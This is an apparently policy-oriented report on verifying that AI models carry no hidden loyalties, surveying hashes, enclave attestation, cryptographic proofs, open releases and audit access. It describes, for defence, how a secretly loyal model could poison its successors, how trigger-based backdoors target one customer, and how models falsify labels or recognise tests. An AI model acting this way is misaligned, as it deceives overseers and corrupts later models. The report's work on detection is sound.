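Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described a version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that translates the source code programmers write into instructions for the machine. Thompson showed that a doctored compiler could add a secret entrance to the login program whenever it translated that program. It could also recognise its own source code and add the malicious code to every new version of itself. The attacker could then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source code. The secret entrance would still be there, but anyone who read the source code of the login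 program or the compiler would find nothing wrong.

AI developers now use existing models to build new ones, much as programmers use compilers to build programs. The existing models filter web pages, write training examples, score answers and write the code that runs the training. A model with a hidden loyalty could use any of these jobs to pass it on to the new model. Forethought's worst case is a secretly loyal model that does most of a company's research and makes sure its successors share the loyalty. A country that builds its national model on a foreign one may inherit influence more directly, through the weights.

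In the 2000s, David Wheeler developed a test for Thompson's trick called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final result should match it bit for bit. The second compiler can have other flaws as long as it is free of the same trick, so an attacker would need to have corrupted both.

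Wheeler's test applies fairly directly to the software that trains a model. OPEN-1B relies on Gensyn's proprietary arithmetic library. If that library were doctored, auditors who replayed a step with it would get the same doctored result and see a perfect match. An independent program that does the same arithmetic would expose the tampering, and Hawkeye suggests that people can write one.

The test works less well for a model that acts as teacher or judge. A developer could replace the suspect teacher with an unrelated one and train again, but the new teacher would produce different text, so the weights would differ even if neither teacher had a hidden influence. The developer could only compare how the two students behave, and that comparison has all the limits of testing. Using unrelated models still seems worthwhile, since most experiments find that traits pass less easily between them.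 But it wouldn't remove an influence that all the available teachers share, such as a tendency to favour the Chinese government when answering in Chinese.

### What the law requires developers to publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, which is far less than a training record. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

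Under the template, a developer names the large public datasets it used and describes licensed and user data in general terms. It also lists the web domains it took the most content from, normally the top 10%. It must state whether it trained on text from other AI models and name any of those models that are on the market, which is a first step towards tracing inherited influence.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level description of the datasets behind any generative AI system they have offered to Californians since 2022, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, and whether they used AI-generated data. xAI sued to overturn the law days before it took effect, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law.

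Neither law requires a developer to publish the data or prove that the description is true. Even an accurate summary could easily omit a small site that hosts 250 poisoned documents. It would also reveal little about state propaganda, since Waight and colleagues found most of the scripted news outside known government and news sites.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a much stronger check, in which a national public trust would collect the training data, license it to companies, and verify that they trained on nothing else. The trust would already have the data, so developers would have one fewer secret to protect. But it would also choose the training data for every licensed model, so a government that captured the trust could influence all of those models at once. The trust would therefore need the safeguards the paper proposes, which include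 a board with varied views and regular reports to the legislature.

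## Checking that the model in use is the one that was examined

An audit's findings apply only to the files the auditors examined. Auditors may read a developer's training record, question its model for weeks and honestly report that they found nothing wrong. But someone who types a question into the developer's website can't see which files produced the answer, and it may have come from a different model. Claim A, that the model in use is the one that was examined, is meant to rule this out.

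The model in use can differ from the one that was examined even if nobody is dishonest. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, a conference report from the research organisation FAR.AI, summarises a talk by Ben Bucknall on how companies switch between checkpoints, serve compressed versions of a model at busy times, and install updates without notice. Users have no reliable way to tell when this happens. Bucknall compared the situation to the early internet, when a computer could send messages under a false address.

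The answers can also change while the weights stay the same, as when somebody edited Grok's system prompt. A company could add an instruction only for customers in one country, or send one ministry's questions to an altered copy while everyone else, including the auditors, gets the original. If the model retrieves web pages, the people who wrote those pages influence the answer, whichever model is used.

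### Hashes and repeatable answers

Auditors can identify a model by a hash of its weights, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. If the auditors publish the hash of the model they examined and the company publishes the hash of the model it serves, anyone can compare the two.

Besides the weights, the hash has to cover the system prompt, the serving software and the settings that control randomness. Otherwise the company could change the model's answers without changing the hash. A compressed version of the model has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically, so auditors would need to examine every version the company serves.

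A published hash doesn't prove which model produced an answer, because a company can print the right hash beside an answer from the wrong model. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, anyone who has a copy with the right hash can check the answer by running the question again and comparing the outputs.

An ordinary server can give different answers to the same question, even with the deliberate randomness switched off. Servers process many customers' questions together, and the size of the batch changes the rounding errors that also make training hard to repeat. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that a single changed token then changes every later one. Solberg's solution is to rewrite the model so that it calculates only with whole numbers and the input fully determines every rounding step and random choice.

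Converting the model to whole numbers makes it slightly less accurate. On a standard collection of text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The converted model is still a different model, so an audit of the original wouldn't cover it.

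Repeating the calculation also requires someone the customer trusts who has the weights. A company with a closed model won't give customers the weights, so customers need evidence from the company's own machines.

### Chips that sign what they run

Some chips can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) how such a chip produces an attestation, which is signed evidence of what it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that anyone can use to check that a signature is genuine. As the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a hash of the next before handing over control. The chip then signs the full set of hashes.

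A customer's computer can request this signed report before sending anything. It includes a random number in the request so that the operator can't reuse an old report, then compares the hashes in the report with the expected ones. The report also contains an encryption key that the enclave created at start-up. The customer's computer encrypts the question with that key, so only the attested enclave can read it.

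A matching hash is useful only if someone knows what the software does. Trask and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the source code in a form that anyone can rebuild into exactly the same program. If a different program has been substituted, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the published code and finding that the hashes differ.

The customer still has to trust the chip maker, which holds the certification keys and writes low-level software that outsiders can't inspect. Trask and colleagues argue that the maker and the cloud provider would have to collude to break the guarantees. That may be too optimistic, because academic researchers have broken the protections of such chips, often with physical access to the machine, and a company that runs its own data centre has that access.

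Attestation takes little computation compared with the cryptographic proofs discussed below. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5%, citing Nvidia's measurements from 2023. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which fitted on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and they name clusters of many chips as the next milestone.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, in *Attestable Audits*, propose using the same hardware for the audit and the service. The auditors' tests would run in an enclave, and users could later verify that they were talking to a model that had passed. They have built a prototype.

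### AVERI's double-blind pilot

In the summer of 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used an enclave to test a commercial model. Auditors usually have to send their questions to the developer's servers, where the questions might end up in future training data, because developers seldom hand over their weights. In the pilot, both the questions and the weights went into an enclave on Google Cloud in encrypted form.

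The questions, which no model had ever processed, came from a reserve set in the AILuminate safety benchmark and covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. According to AVERI's report on the pilot, which MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises, AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. It then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. AVERI took no payment for the work. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

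The 2026 pilot was an advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute because both sides now had confidential material to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the earlier trial used only public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and part of a public dataset.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that Google cannot see the evaluators' questions. The technical report, which AVERI co-wrote, gives a more qualified account. The evaluation's design lets each side hide parts of its code as long as the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. Gemini relied on too much proprietary code for this to work fully, and AVERI accepted code that nobody outside Google could completely check.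 Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the hash of Google's enclave operating system by rebuilding it, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Trask and colleagues base their confidence on the cloud provider having too little incentive to cheat. But in the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model AVERI was testing. A rival cloud provider would have been a better host, though Google would have had to trust it with the model's weights.

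The pilot was designed to keep information secret, and it doesn't establish claim A. The technical report describes no comparison between the weights Google sent to the enclave and those it uses to serve the public.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Cryptography can replace trust in the chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced that output from that exact input. To make the proof, the developer writes every step of the calculation as equations. The customer's computer tests these equations at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights hidden.

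These proofs have become much faster to produce. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip to prove a run covering 4,096 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than four times as large. Producing such a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. It costs 6.4 cents at public prices, and checking the proof takes 19 seconds on an ordinary processor.

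Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, though. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits open-weight models.

Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype of what it calls provable inference, as *AViD Workshop 2026* notes. Its FlashProve system hides the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for any one token. On one H100 chip it processes about 111 tokens per second, in stretches of 1,024 tokens. According to Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, a proof covers only one token of the reply by default, though an optional setting checks all of them by a looser standard. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check the random choices a model makes, and that a reply the company has cut short passes as a complete one. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) works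 on proofs of full replies for commercial services.

Other methods save effort by checking only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves that a sample of the model's layers was computed correctly, and includes one run on a Llama-2 model with 70 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI* reveals the values along a path through the network, and verifying them takes about 12 milliseconds. Such checks are more likely to miss a cheat that alters only a small part of the calculation.

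A company can also save money by proving only a sample of its answers. At 6.4 cents each, proofs for a billion conversations a day would cost $64 million a day. Proving one conversation in 10,000, chosen at random after the company has given its answers, would cost $6,400 a day. If the company had used the wrong model in one conversation in 10,000, this would catch about ten cases a day on average. But if it had doctored only a hundred answers to one minister, the chance of catching any of them would be about 1%. Proofs of all hundred would cost $6.40, so the minister would do better to demand them.

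### Following one question through the system

Suppose a ministry official asks a chatbot which of two military radios to buy, and the company uses all four tools.

| What happens | What it proves | Whom the official still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The official's computer looks up the hash that the auditors published | Which model, system prompt and software the auditors approved | The auditors |
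| The server's chip signs a report, and its hashes match | The approved model and software are running in the enclave | The chip maker, anyone with physical access to the chip, and those who checked the software |
| The model answers in a repeatable way, and the official saves the exchange | Nothing yet, but a re-run can later show whether the approved model gives this answer | Whoever holds the weights and does the re-run |
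| A zero-knowledge proof arrives some minutes later | The committed weights turned this input into this answer | The cryptography, the authors of the checking program, and the auditors who matched the commitment to the model |

With the last step, the company can prove which model answered without relying on the chip maker. But it has to know the question to produce the proof, so without an enclave the official can't keep the question private from the company.

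All of this applies to the full input, which includes the official's question, the system prompt and any web pages the chatbot retrieved. The official needs to see the prompt and pages, or at least have their hashes. If the chatbot read one manufacturer's marketing page before answering, its advice could be slanted even if the official could prove that the approved model had read that page.

These methods can't yet be combined to check the largest models. The proofs work on versions of models that compute in whole numbers, which few companies serve, while the AVERI pilot ran an ordinary model on one chip.

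### Tang's three steps

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, has proposed a way for developers to start sooner. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, observes that the "Model 4.5" people use today and the one they use tomorrow may be different models. Makers of operating systems already publish a hash for each component. Tang wants AI developers to do something similar, in three steps:

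1. The developer publishes a hash as part of the name of every version it serves, and makes the version's answers repeatable. SGLang, a program for serving models, already has a setting for this.
2. It runs the safety tests it reports at release inside trusted hardware, which keeps a permanent record of the inputs and complete transcripts.
3. It places an identical copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to a date or condition for releasing it, such as when public models have overtaken it on every risk that evaluators track. Anyone can then check the hash and repeat the tests.

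Until the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

The first step would be useful even without the others, because a hospital or ministry could see that a model had changed and ask whether anyone had examined the new version. The second step would stop a developer from quietly dropping transcripts it didn't like, though the developer could still choose easy tests.

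The third is the most valuable for finding hidden influence, because investigators could examine an old model with tools that didn't exist when it was in use. A developer that planted a loyalty would know that the evidence might become public. But the release could come years after the hidden influence had taken effect. Tang doesn't say who would hold the copy, which would be an obvious target for a government that wanted to steal or suppress it.

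### Published prompts and tests by customers

Some companies, including xAI and Anthropic, publish their system prompts. Readers can then criticise the instructions, but they can't tell whether the published text is complete or current. xAI's was missing at least one line. An attestation that covered the prompt would show whether the published text matches the prompt in use.

Customers can sometimes detect a hidden prompt without the company's help. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a clue, the number of tokens that a service reports having processed. If that number is higher than the customer's own text accounts for, someone has probably added more text.

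*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test for a swapped model that compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy. For each prompt, the tester scores one answer from the service and many from the copy, then ranks the service's answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a cluster of high or low ranks suggests a substitution. The test can detect compressed and fine-tuned versions as well as complete replacements.

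A company might send only a fraction of its customers' questions to a cheaper model. This is harder to detect because honest companies also alter a model's answers, through undocumented settings and default prompts. Such settings shift all the answers somewhat, whereas a partial swap produces a few that the advertised model would hardly ever give. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses this difference to test for partial swaps.

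AgentProv compares how models use tools, such as which function they call for a given task, because a hidden system prompt affects tool use less than it affects wording. This avoids falsely accusing honest companies of swapping models. But an undisclosed prompt can itself be a hidden influence, so a test that ignores such prompts would be unsuitable for someone trying to rule out hidden influence.

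Researchers developed these tests mainly to catch companies that save money by serving a cheaper model. A copy fine-tuned to favour one radio maker would answer almost every other question normally, so the test statistics might barely change. Comparing answers with a trusted copy is practical mainly for open-weight models. Customers of a closed model can save its answers and repeat the questions later. This may reveal a change, but not a fault that was there from the start.

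### A faithful copy of a disloyal model

None of these tools shows that the model is free of hidden influence. If auditors miss a hidden loyalty, a matching hash proves only that customers are getting the model the auditors wrongly approved. The match could even do harm if buyers take "verified" to mean that someone has ruled out hidden influence.

Proof that the model in use is the one that was audited makes an attacker's work harder. Without it, a company could show auditors a clean model and serve another, or insert a hidden loyalty for the week before an election and then remove it. If proof is required, the attacker has to insert the loyalty before the audit, so every examiner has a chance to find it, and can't quietly remove it afterwards. If a customer later reports suspicious advice, investigators can examine the exact model that gave it.

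Even if every customer uses the same approved model, with the same hash, the attacker can make it treat them differently by choosing a trigger that only one of them will supply. For example, the model could behave normally until it reads the ministry's name at the top of a document, and then recommend the principal's radios.

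## What open weights and fully open releases let outsiders check

A company that keeps its weights secret needs signed reports or cryptographic proofs to show customers which model answered them. If it publishes the weights, a ministry can download the file, compute its hash and run the model on its own machines, where the developer can't swap the weights or add a hidden prompt. The ministry can also question the model as often as it likes, examine its internals and retrain it without asking permission. Further checks depend on what else the developer publishes.

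### The parts of a model

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that the usual choice between "open" and "closed" comes from ordinary software, where openness mostly meant publishing the source code. An AI system has more parts, each of which helps to test different claims, and its developer can publish some and withhold others.

| Part | Claims it helps to test | What outsiders can do with it |
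|---|---|---|
| Weights | A (the model in use is the one examined), C (it favours no named party), partly D (it favours nobody) | Hash and run the exact file, compare how it treats rival parties, examine its internal activity |
| Training data | B (how the developer trained it), partly C and D | Search for planted or slanted text, trace where a bias may come from |
| Code and settings | B | Repeat the training, if they also have the data |
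| Checkpoints | B, partly C and D | Re-run single segments, find out when a behaviour first appeared |
| Evaluation records | C | Repeat the developer's tests, notice what it didn't test |
| Behaviour rules and system prompts | A, C | Compare what the model does with what the developer says it should do |

None of these parts provides much evidence for claim E, that no outside body has pressured the developer. Nobel and colleagues also count the people behind a model among its components, and evidence of pressure would probably have to come from them.

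Most "open" releases consist mainly of weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks AI developers for more, including a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided such a description.

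### Removing the censorship from DeepSeek's R1

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, users of its chatbot soon noticed that it avoided questions about Chinese politics. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) showed that the censorship was also in the weights that anyone could download, so a filter on the website could not have been the only cause. The researchers collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not flag as unsafe. R1 refused only 3% outright and answered the rest with stock phrases favourable to China. The researchers then asked it 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and it censored all 30 on 66 of the topics.

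*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders can't easily tell whether a closed model's restriction comes from its weights or from a filter around them. The difference matters to anyone who wants to remove the restriction, because users who run the weights themselves avoid the website's filter but still get whatever training put into the model.

Perplexity, the AI search company, tried to remove R1's censorship by retraining the model. The company identified about 300 censored topics, wrote 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 to answer factually. Naseh and colleagues tested the retrained model, R1-1776, on their 10,030 prompts, and it censored none of them.

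Retraining stopped R1-1776 from avoiding censored subjects but did not make it a reliable source on them. The researchers had also found a way to get uncensored answers from the original R1, and they used two OpenAI models to judge which answers were more accurate. One rated R1-1776's answers as better 42% of the time and the other 37.5%. In one example, R1-1776 had described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which the judge marked as false.

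Some of the censorship also came back when a smaller version of R1-1776, with 70 billion parameters, was compressed. Perplexity had found this version free of political censorship on a fixed set of questions. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) ran it at full precision and in a compressed form that stores each weight in 8 bits to save memory. The compressed model refused ten groups of China-related topics, none of which the full-precision model refused. Presumably the retraining had changed the weights so little that rounding them undid much of its effect.

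A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full model but was serving customers the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Anyone with enough hardware could have found the cause, because the weights were public and both versions were easy to make. Customers of a closed model would have seen the refusals, but they couldn't have run the two versions side by side.

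### What the weights don't reveal

Rager and colleagues' method finds topics a model refuses to discuss, but it doesn't show whether someone trained the model to refuse them or it learned to do so by accident. The researchers say outsiders need the training data to find that out. R1 is an easy case because China's content rules are public. If an open-weight model slightly favored one firm's radios, testers could measure the preference precisely and still not know whether it came from an engineer's instruction or from the firm's marketing pages.

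Installing such a habit may take very little data. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, but its mathematics and science scores hardly differed from those of a model trained without the 30 answers. Published benchmark results would therefore not have revealed the change. But the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts. The amount of censorship a model inherits therefore seems to depend heavily on which examples the developer includes.

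A backdoor in public weights can also go unnoticed. In theory, some backdoors can't be found by any efficient test, and auditors with full access to open-weight models have missed many cruder hidden behaviours. Wide use offers little protection, because most people who download a model never inspect it. Open models also pass through more hands than closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that developers had shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. Any of these developers could have added a backdoor, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that such long supply chains make it easier for a single person to insert one. Comparing hashes with the original developer's file would reveal tampering in a supposed copy, but not in a variant, whose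 hash would differ from the original's anyway.

The largest models also need expensive hardware. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, too much to fit on twelve Nvidia H100 chips. Many users therefore send their questions to a hosting company. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text through OpenRouter had open weights. Users who rely on a host have to trust it to run the right weights without additions, although they can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy.

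### What Olmo's full release adds

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes models along with a record of how it made them. When it released Olmo 3 in November 2025, it published what it calls the entire "model flow". Ai2's *Olmo 3* promises "full traceability back to training data". Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, describes five smaller models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 released their training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart.

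This lets outsiders test claim B by re-running the training between any two checkpoints, or even the whole of pre-training. Ai2 says that pre-training the smallest model takes about a day on one eight-chip machine, and that training the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. A well-equipped university could repeat the smallest run and perhaps the largest.

Checkpoints could also help to explain a bias. If auditors found that an Olmicro model favoured one radio maker, they could ask successive checkpoints the same questions, see when the preference appeared, and read the training data used just before that point. This would work best if the preference appeared suddenly. Researchers have used the checkpoints of Pythia, an older family of open models, to study how models memorise text and develop new abilities.

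Public data also lets researchers measure how well their auditing methods work. Rager and colleagues tested theirs on a version of Tulu 3, which Ai2 had made by post-training one of Meta's Llama models on published data. That data covers 36 topics on which the model should refuse or hold back, and the method found 31 of them. No one can calculate such a score for R1, because DeepSeek hasn't published a list of what it trained the model to avoid. The tests also showed that a simple method can work on one model and fail on another. Asking Tulu 3 what it wouldn't discuss worked almost as well as the researchers' method, but the same approach revealed none of R1's forbidden Chinese topics.

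The study of Chinese state media in training data likewise depended on a public collection of web text. Researchers can't search a closed developer's data this way.

Even a full release doesn't prove that a model is free of hidden influence. Ai2 pre-trained the Olmicro models on up to 5 trillion tokens, far more than anyone could read, and that data could include a few hundred poisoned documents. Fully open models also tend to be small. The largest Olmicro model performs about as well as other open models of its size, but far worse than the models a ministry could rent from a leading company. Larger developers have reasons not to follow Ai2's example. Rager and colleagues note that training data is a competitive advantage and that revealing it can have legal consequences.

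### What the major releases of 2026 disclose

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are much less open than Olmicro. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, led the open models at the start of December. Outsiders can inspect the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and its Chinese rivals, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but they don't have the full training record they would need to test claim B.

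Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October, along with a compressed version and a model card (a short description of the model). *Mistral Large 4* (2026), from the German AI news site KIberblick, says that a detailed technical report was to follow. Mistral advertises the model as "trained from scratch on European infrastructure with clear lineage from inception to release", which is a version of claim B. This would reassure a government worried about influence inherited from a foreign model, but a buyer can't confirm it from the weights and the model card.

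Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December and calls it "a fully open-weights model". The phrase is easy to confuse with "fully open model", which would also include the data, code and checkpoints. Amazon published the weights under its own licence, with a model card and benchmark scores. Outsiders cannot repeat some of the benchmarks because they are private tests based on Amazon's own business, though keeping them private does prevent models from training on them.

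For all of these models, outsiders can test claim C thoroughly and look for evidence against claim D. They can confirm claim A for themselves if they run the weights on their own machines. Among the 2026 releases discussed here, only Ai2's lets them test claim B in any depth.

### What openness costs

A developer can't take back weights once people have copied them. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model but couldn't recall the copies. If someone found a hidden loyalty in an open model, the developer could publish a clean version but couldn't make anyone install it.

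Anyone who can retrain a model to discuss Tiananmen can also retrain it to help with cyberattacks. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, compared with 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but these figures are for the models as released, before anyone retrains them. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open language models to disable their safeguards, and altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data sometimes gives protection that is harder to remove. One team greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats this way, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. However, similar filtering was ineffective when others applied it to gpt-oss.

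Buyers of open models also give up some capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before each open release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a general index:

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

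The gap grows until the next open release, and by 3 December it was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also varies by task. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that open models trail by six to seven months on hacking skills. On one of Amazon's private software engineering tests, Ergo scored 65.4 and the closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, but Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. A ministry that wants help with procurement papers might hardly notice a three-month delay, while one that defends networks against the newest attacks might find it unacceptable.

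A developer that releases its weights loses revenue because competitors can host its model and charge less. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and other work that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Investors worry that such models will leave the leading companies with little profit. Mistral protects itself with a licence that, as KIberblick describes it, lets people use Large 4 for free until they want to sell hosting of it.

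### Should the most capable models be open?

The AI Frontiers article makes a strong case for open frontier models. If the most capable models are all closed, businesses and public agencies that come to depend on them will have to rent them from a handful of companies. They will have only those companies' word that a model doesn't repeat propaganda or put backdoors into code. With an open model, they can look for such faults themselves and keep their data on their own machines. The article accepts that open models are easier to misuse, but argues that other safeguards remain, such as banks that block suspicious payments and laboratories that check DNA orders. It also argues that governments should restrict openness only on firm evidence of harm.

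This argument is particularly strong for hidden influence, since an owner who wants to sway millions of people could do so most effectively with a closed model that no other model matches. Its weak point is the August 2025 claim that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. Models have improved a great deal since then, including at hacking.

The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that the developer cannot undo the release if the model proves dangerous, whereas a developer that withholds a model can still release it later. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that people may misuse a model before anyone learns that it has crossed a dangerous threshold. Open weights also let people who want to influence models practise on a copy and then distribute altered versions. And developers can let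 auditors inspect a model without releasing it to everyone.

The danger added by releasing another open model depends on what people can already download. Releasing a model three or four months behind the frontier adds little if an equally capable one is already public, but releasing the world's most capable model could give attackers something new. This favours opening older models, as Tang proposes, over both immediate release and permanent secrecy. However, opening older models is less helpful to people who want to check the newest model while they are using it.

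Several intermediate proposals are meant to reduce the risk before release. The Centre for Future Generations wants developers to open each model in proportion to how safe they have shown it to be, with AI safety institutes developing the tests and thresholds. It points out that one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. According to the AI Frontiers article, it would be acceptable to require outside evaluation before release, with the findings shared with government institutes and a written record of why the developer went ahead.

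Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and only then publishes the weights. Mistral did something similar with Large 4. It planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. But Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, and the model's score on one coding benchmark rose from 28% to 41%, so the published weights were not the ones people had tested at the start. A staged release gives better assurance if the developer freezes the model before testing or has the final version tested again.

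A developer could also publish the parts that are hardest to misuse, such as its behaviour rules, evaluation records and much of its post-training data, and give the weights only to vetted researchers. Those researchers could then use white-box tools and retrain a copy without the weights becoming public. Customers still couldn't run the model themselves, and the weights would be only as secure as the least careful laboratory that held them. Unless someone else had a say, the developer would choose the researchers and could drop any whose findings it disliked.

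## What outside auditors may see, and what obliges developers to show it

Auditors usually have the best chance of finding a hidden loyalty when they have access to something the developer owns, such as the training data or a copy of the weights that they are allowed to retrain. The developer of a closed model decides what auditors see, unless the law requires it to give them access.

### Kinds of access

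In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than send questions and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors also need to get inside the model and to read the records of how the developer made it. They distinguish five kinds of access:

| Kind of access | What the auditor can do | Use in a search for hidden influence |
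|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Compare how the model treats rival parties |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as how probable each next word was | Notice a preference too slight to change the answer |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model, including retraining, without being able to copy the weights | Look for internal signs of a loyalty |
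| White-box | All of this, and copy the weights | Do the same work on the auditor's own machines |
| Outside-the-box | Read the data, code, documents and internal test results | Look for planted examples and trace a bias to a decision |

Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that black-box auditors tend to miss, because the auditors have to guess which inputs matter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying fault.

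In 2021, while lobbying the EU on a draft of the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditors had, because readers can't interpret a clean result without knowing that.

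Later experiments support access to records more strongly than white-box access. The AuditBench agent did best with tools that don't examine the model's internals. Lamerton and Roger learned more from a small sample of the training data than from questioning the model. These results may slightly understate the value of white-box access, since the tools are improving. Kane and colleagues' method may detect a hidden behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know its trigger, but it also requires permission to retrain a copy of the model.

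Another reason to look beyond a model's answers is that models now recognise tests. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra model, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% to 51% of samples. Because of this and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

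Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that such tests come too late, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could use this time to poison its successor. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo was preparing to do embedded evaluation itself, so it is not neutral, but its argument seems right for hidden influence. A model would pass a loyalty on to its successor during development, and an auditor who arrives the week before release would see only the result.

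### The AI Assurance Levels

Two audits with the same access can deserve different amounts of confidence, for example if one lasted a week and the other a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with findings at each level deserving more confidence than those at the level below. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At AAL-4, auditors verify continuously, with methods that should still work if the company tries to deceive them.

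The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The higher levels, according to the paper, require technology that the field has yet to develop.

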